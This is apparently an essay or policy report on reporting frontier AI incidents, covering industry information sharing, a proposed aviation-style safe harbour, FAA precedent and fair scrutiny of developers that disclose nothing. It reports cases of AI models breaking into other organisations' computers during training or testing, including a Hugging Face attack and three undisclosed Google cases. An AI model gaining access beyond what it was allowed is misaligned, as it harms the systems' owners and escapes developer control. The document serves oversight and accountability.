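The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants protection for AI developers that share information. In 2025 its members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous abilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that such sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or harm to their competitive position. It says companies would "rationally limit what they share" if telling a rival about a near miss also triggered a duty to report it to a regulator.

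The Forum therefore wants governments to limit compulsory reporting to clearly defined serious incidents and leave near misses to voluntary channels. It says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. Cotra is more doubtful about private exchanges between competitors, which she says people have tried and found very difficult.

The Forum's members would benefit from narrow reporting duties, which is a reason to be cautious about its advice. But the fear the Forum describes is reasonable, given how state attorneys general used OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack.

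A safe harbour for AI could copy several features of the aviation system. Suppose a model gets into another company's server during a test. The developer would have to warn the other company at once and, within ten days of discovering the incident, report it to a body with no power to impose fines. If it did both, a regulator could not use the report to seek a penalty. The developer would lose this protection if it had broken a rule deliberately, left out important facts, caused serious harm or failed to fix the same fault after an earlier report. The regulator could still investigate using evidence from other sources, and the developer's existing duties to report incidents would continue.

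Such a rule might have led Google to report its three break-ins, which it did not disclose on the grounds that they had caused no harm. Reports might also have given other developers a useful warning, because four developers had accidents in tests involving the same contractor. But developers can only report incidents they have noticed, and Anthropic did not discover its own earliest case until it searched its records in July.

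Critics can object that such protection would shelter negligence. A pilot who reports a mistake is one person whose own life is at stake on the next flight, whereas a company that reports a badly supervised test may have decided to save money on supervision. The company could find it cheaper to report such tests without penalty than to hire more staff.

Under an FAA programme, airlines can avoid fines by disclosing their own violations and fixing them. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 planes. The programme required the airline to stop the violation immediately, but an FAA supervisor let it keep flying the planes for about a week. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty after whistleblowers in the agency raised the matter. An AI safe harbour would fail in the same way if its staff were too close to the developers, so someone independent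 would need to check a sample of cases.

Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, because thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake but only a few companies could have built a model capable of breaking into Hugging Face. The body receiving reports might have to describe a fault in general terms or combine cases from several companies, and outsiders would then lose some of the detail that Cotra thinks science needs. It could instead publish the technical evidence and withhold the company's name, but some readers would guess which company it was.

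A promise from regulators would not stop private lawsuits either. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and prompt reporting does not seem a good reason to excuse a company from paying for damage it caused by breaking into someone's computers. Limiting the safe harbour to government penalties would preserve victims' rights, but give companies less reason to report.

Developers that do not publish safety plans would need a reason to take part in protected reporting. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it from the others. Companies would share accounts of risks, near misses and safeguards with each other and with independent experts, but would give commercially sensitive details only to governments.

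Sharing reported cases only with developers that contribute their own would give Mistral or Z.ai something in return for reporting. But if OpenAI finds a way past safeguards that also works on DeepSeek's models, withholding the warning leaves DeepSeek's users exposed. Urgent warnings should therefore go to every affected developer, and access to the wider collection of cases should be the reward for contributing.

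### Rules for fair comparison

Journalists, researchers and campaigners can make scrutiny more even without waiting for a regulator. They could start by including silent developers in every comparison of companies. A chart that leaves out Mistral because it published no test results should instead give it a row marked "no results published". Readers are less likely to miss a row than a footnote like SaferAI's, and the row would take almost no work to add and would not need a score.

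Critics should also ask every company the same questions. In late July 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins, a reporter could have asked every leading developer whether any of its models had entered another organisation's systems without permission during training or testing in the past year. Google would have had to admit its three cases, refuse to answer or lie. It confirmed them when a newspaper asked in September, so a direct question can produce a disclosure that a general expectation of openness did not.

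Audit questions can apply equally to all developers if they ask about practice rather than compliance with a published plan. For example, auditors can ask how long a high-priority alert about an internal model waits before a person reviews it, whether the company promised a review within 24 hours, a prompt review or nothing. Asking whether a developer followed its safety framework can embarrass only those that have one.

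If a company refuses to answer a question, critics should report the refusal as a finding, with the question and the date. They should distinguish a refusal from a missed email, and both from an answer such as "we do not measure this", which is more informative. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index did not answer its survey, and a news story about Anthropic's answers could mention that in one sentence.

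A company's refusal to talk is evidence that it is not open about its safety work, but it does not prove that the company has had an accident. A rival's silence also does not make a failure that Anthropic or OpenAI admits any less serious, so critics should not go easier on them. A news story about the failure can mention that nobody knows whether the same thing has happened at DeepSeek.
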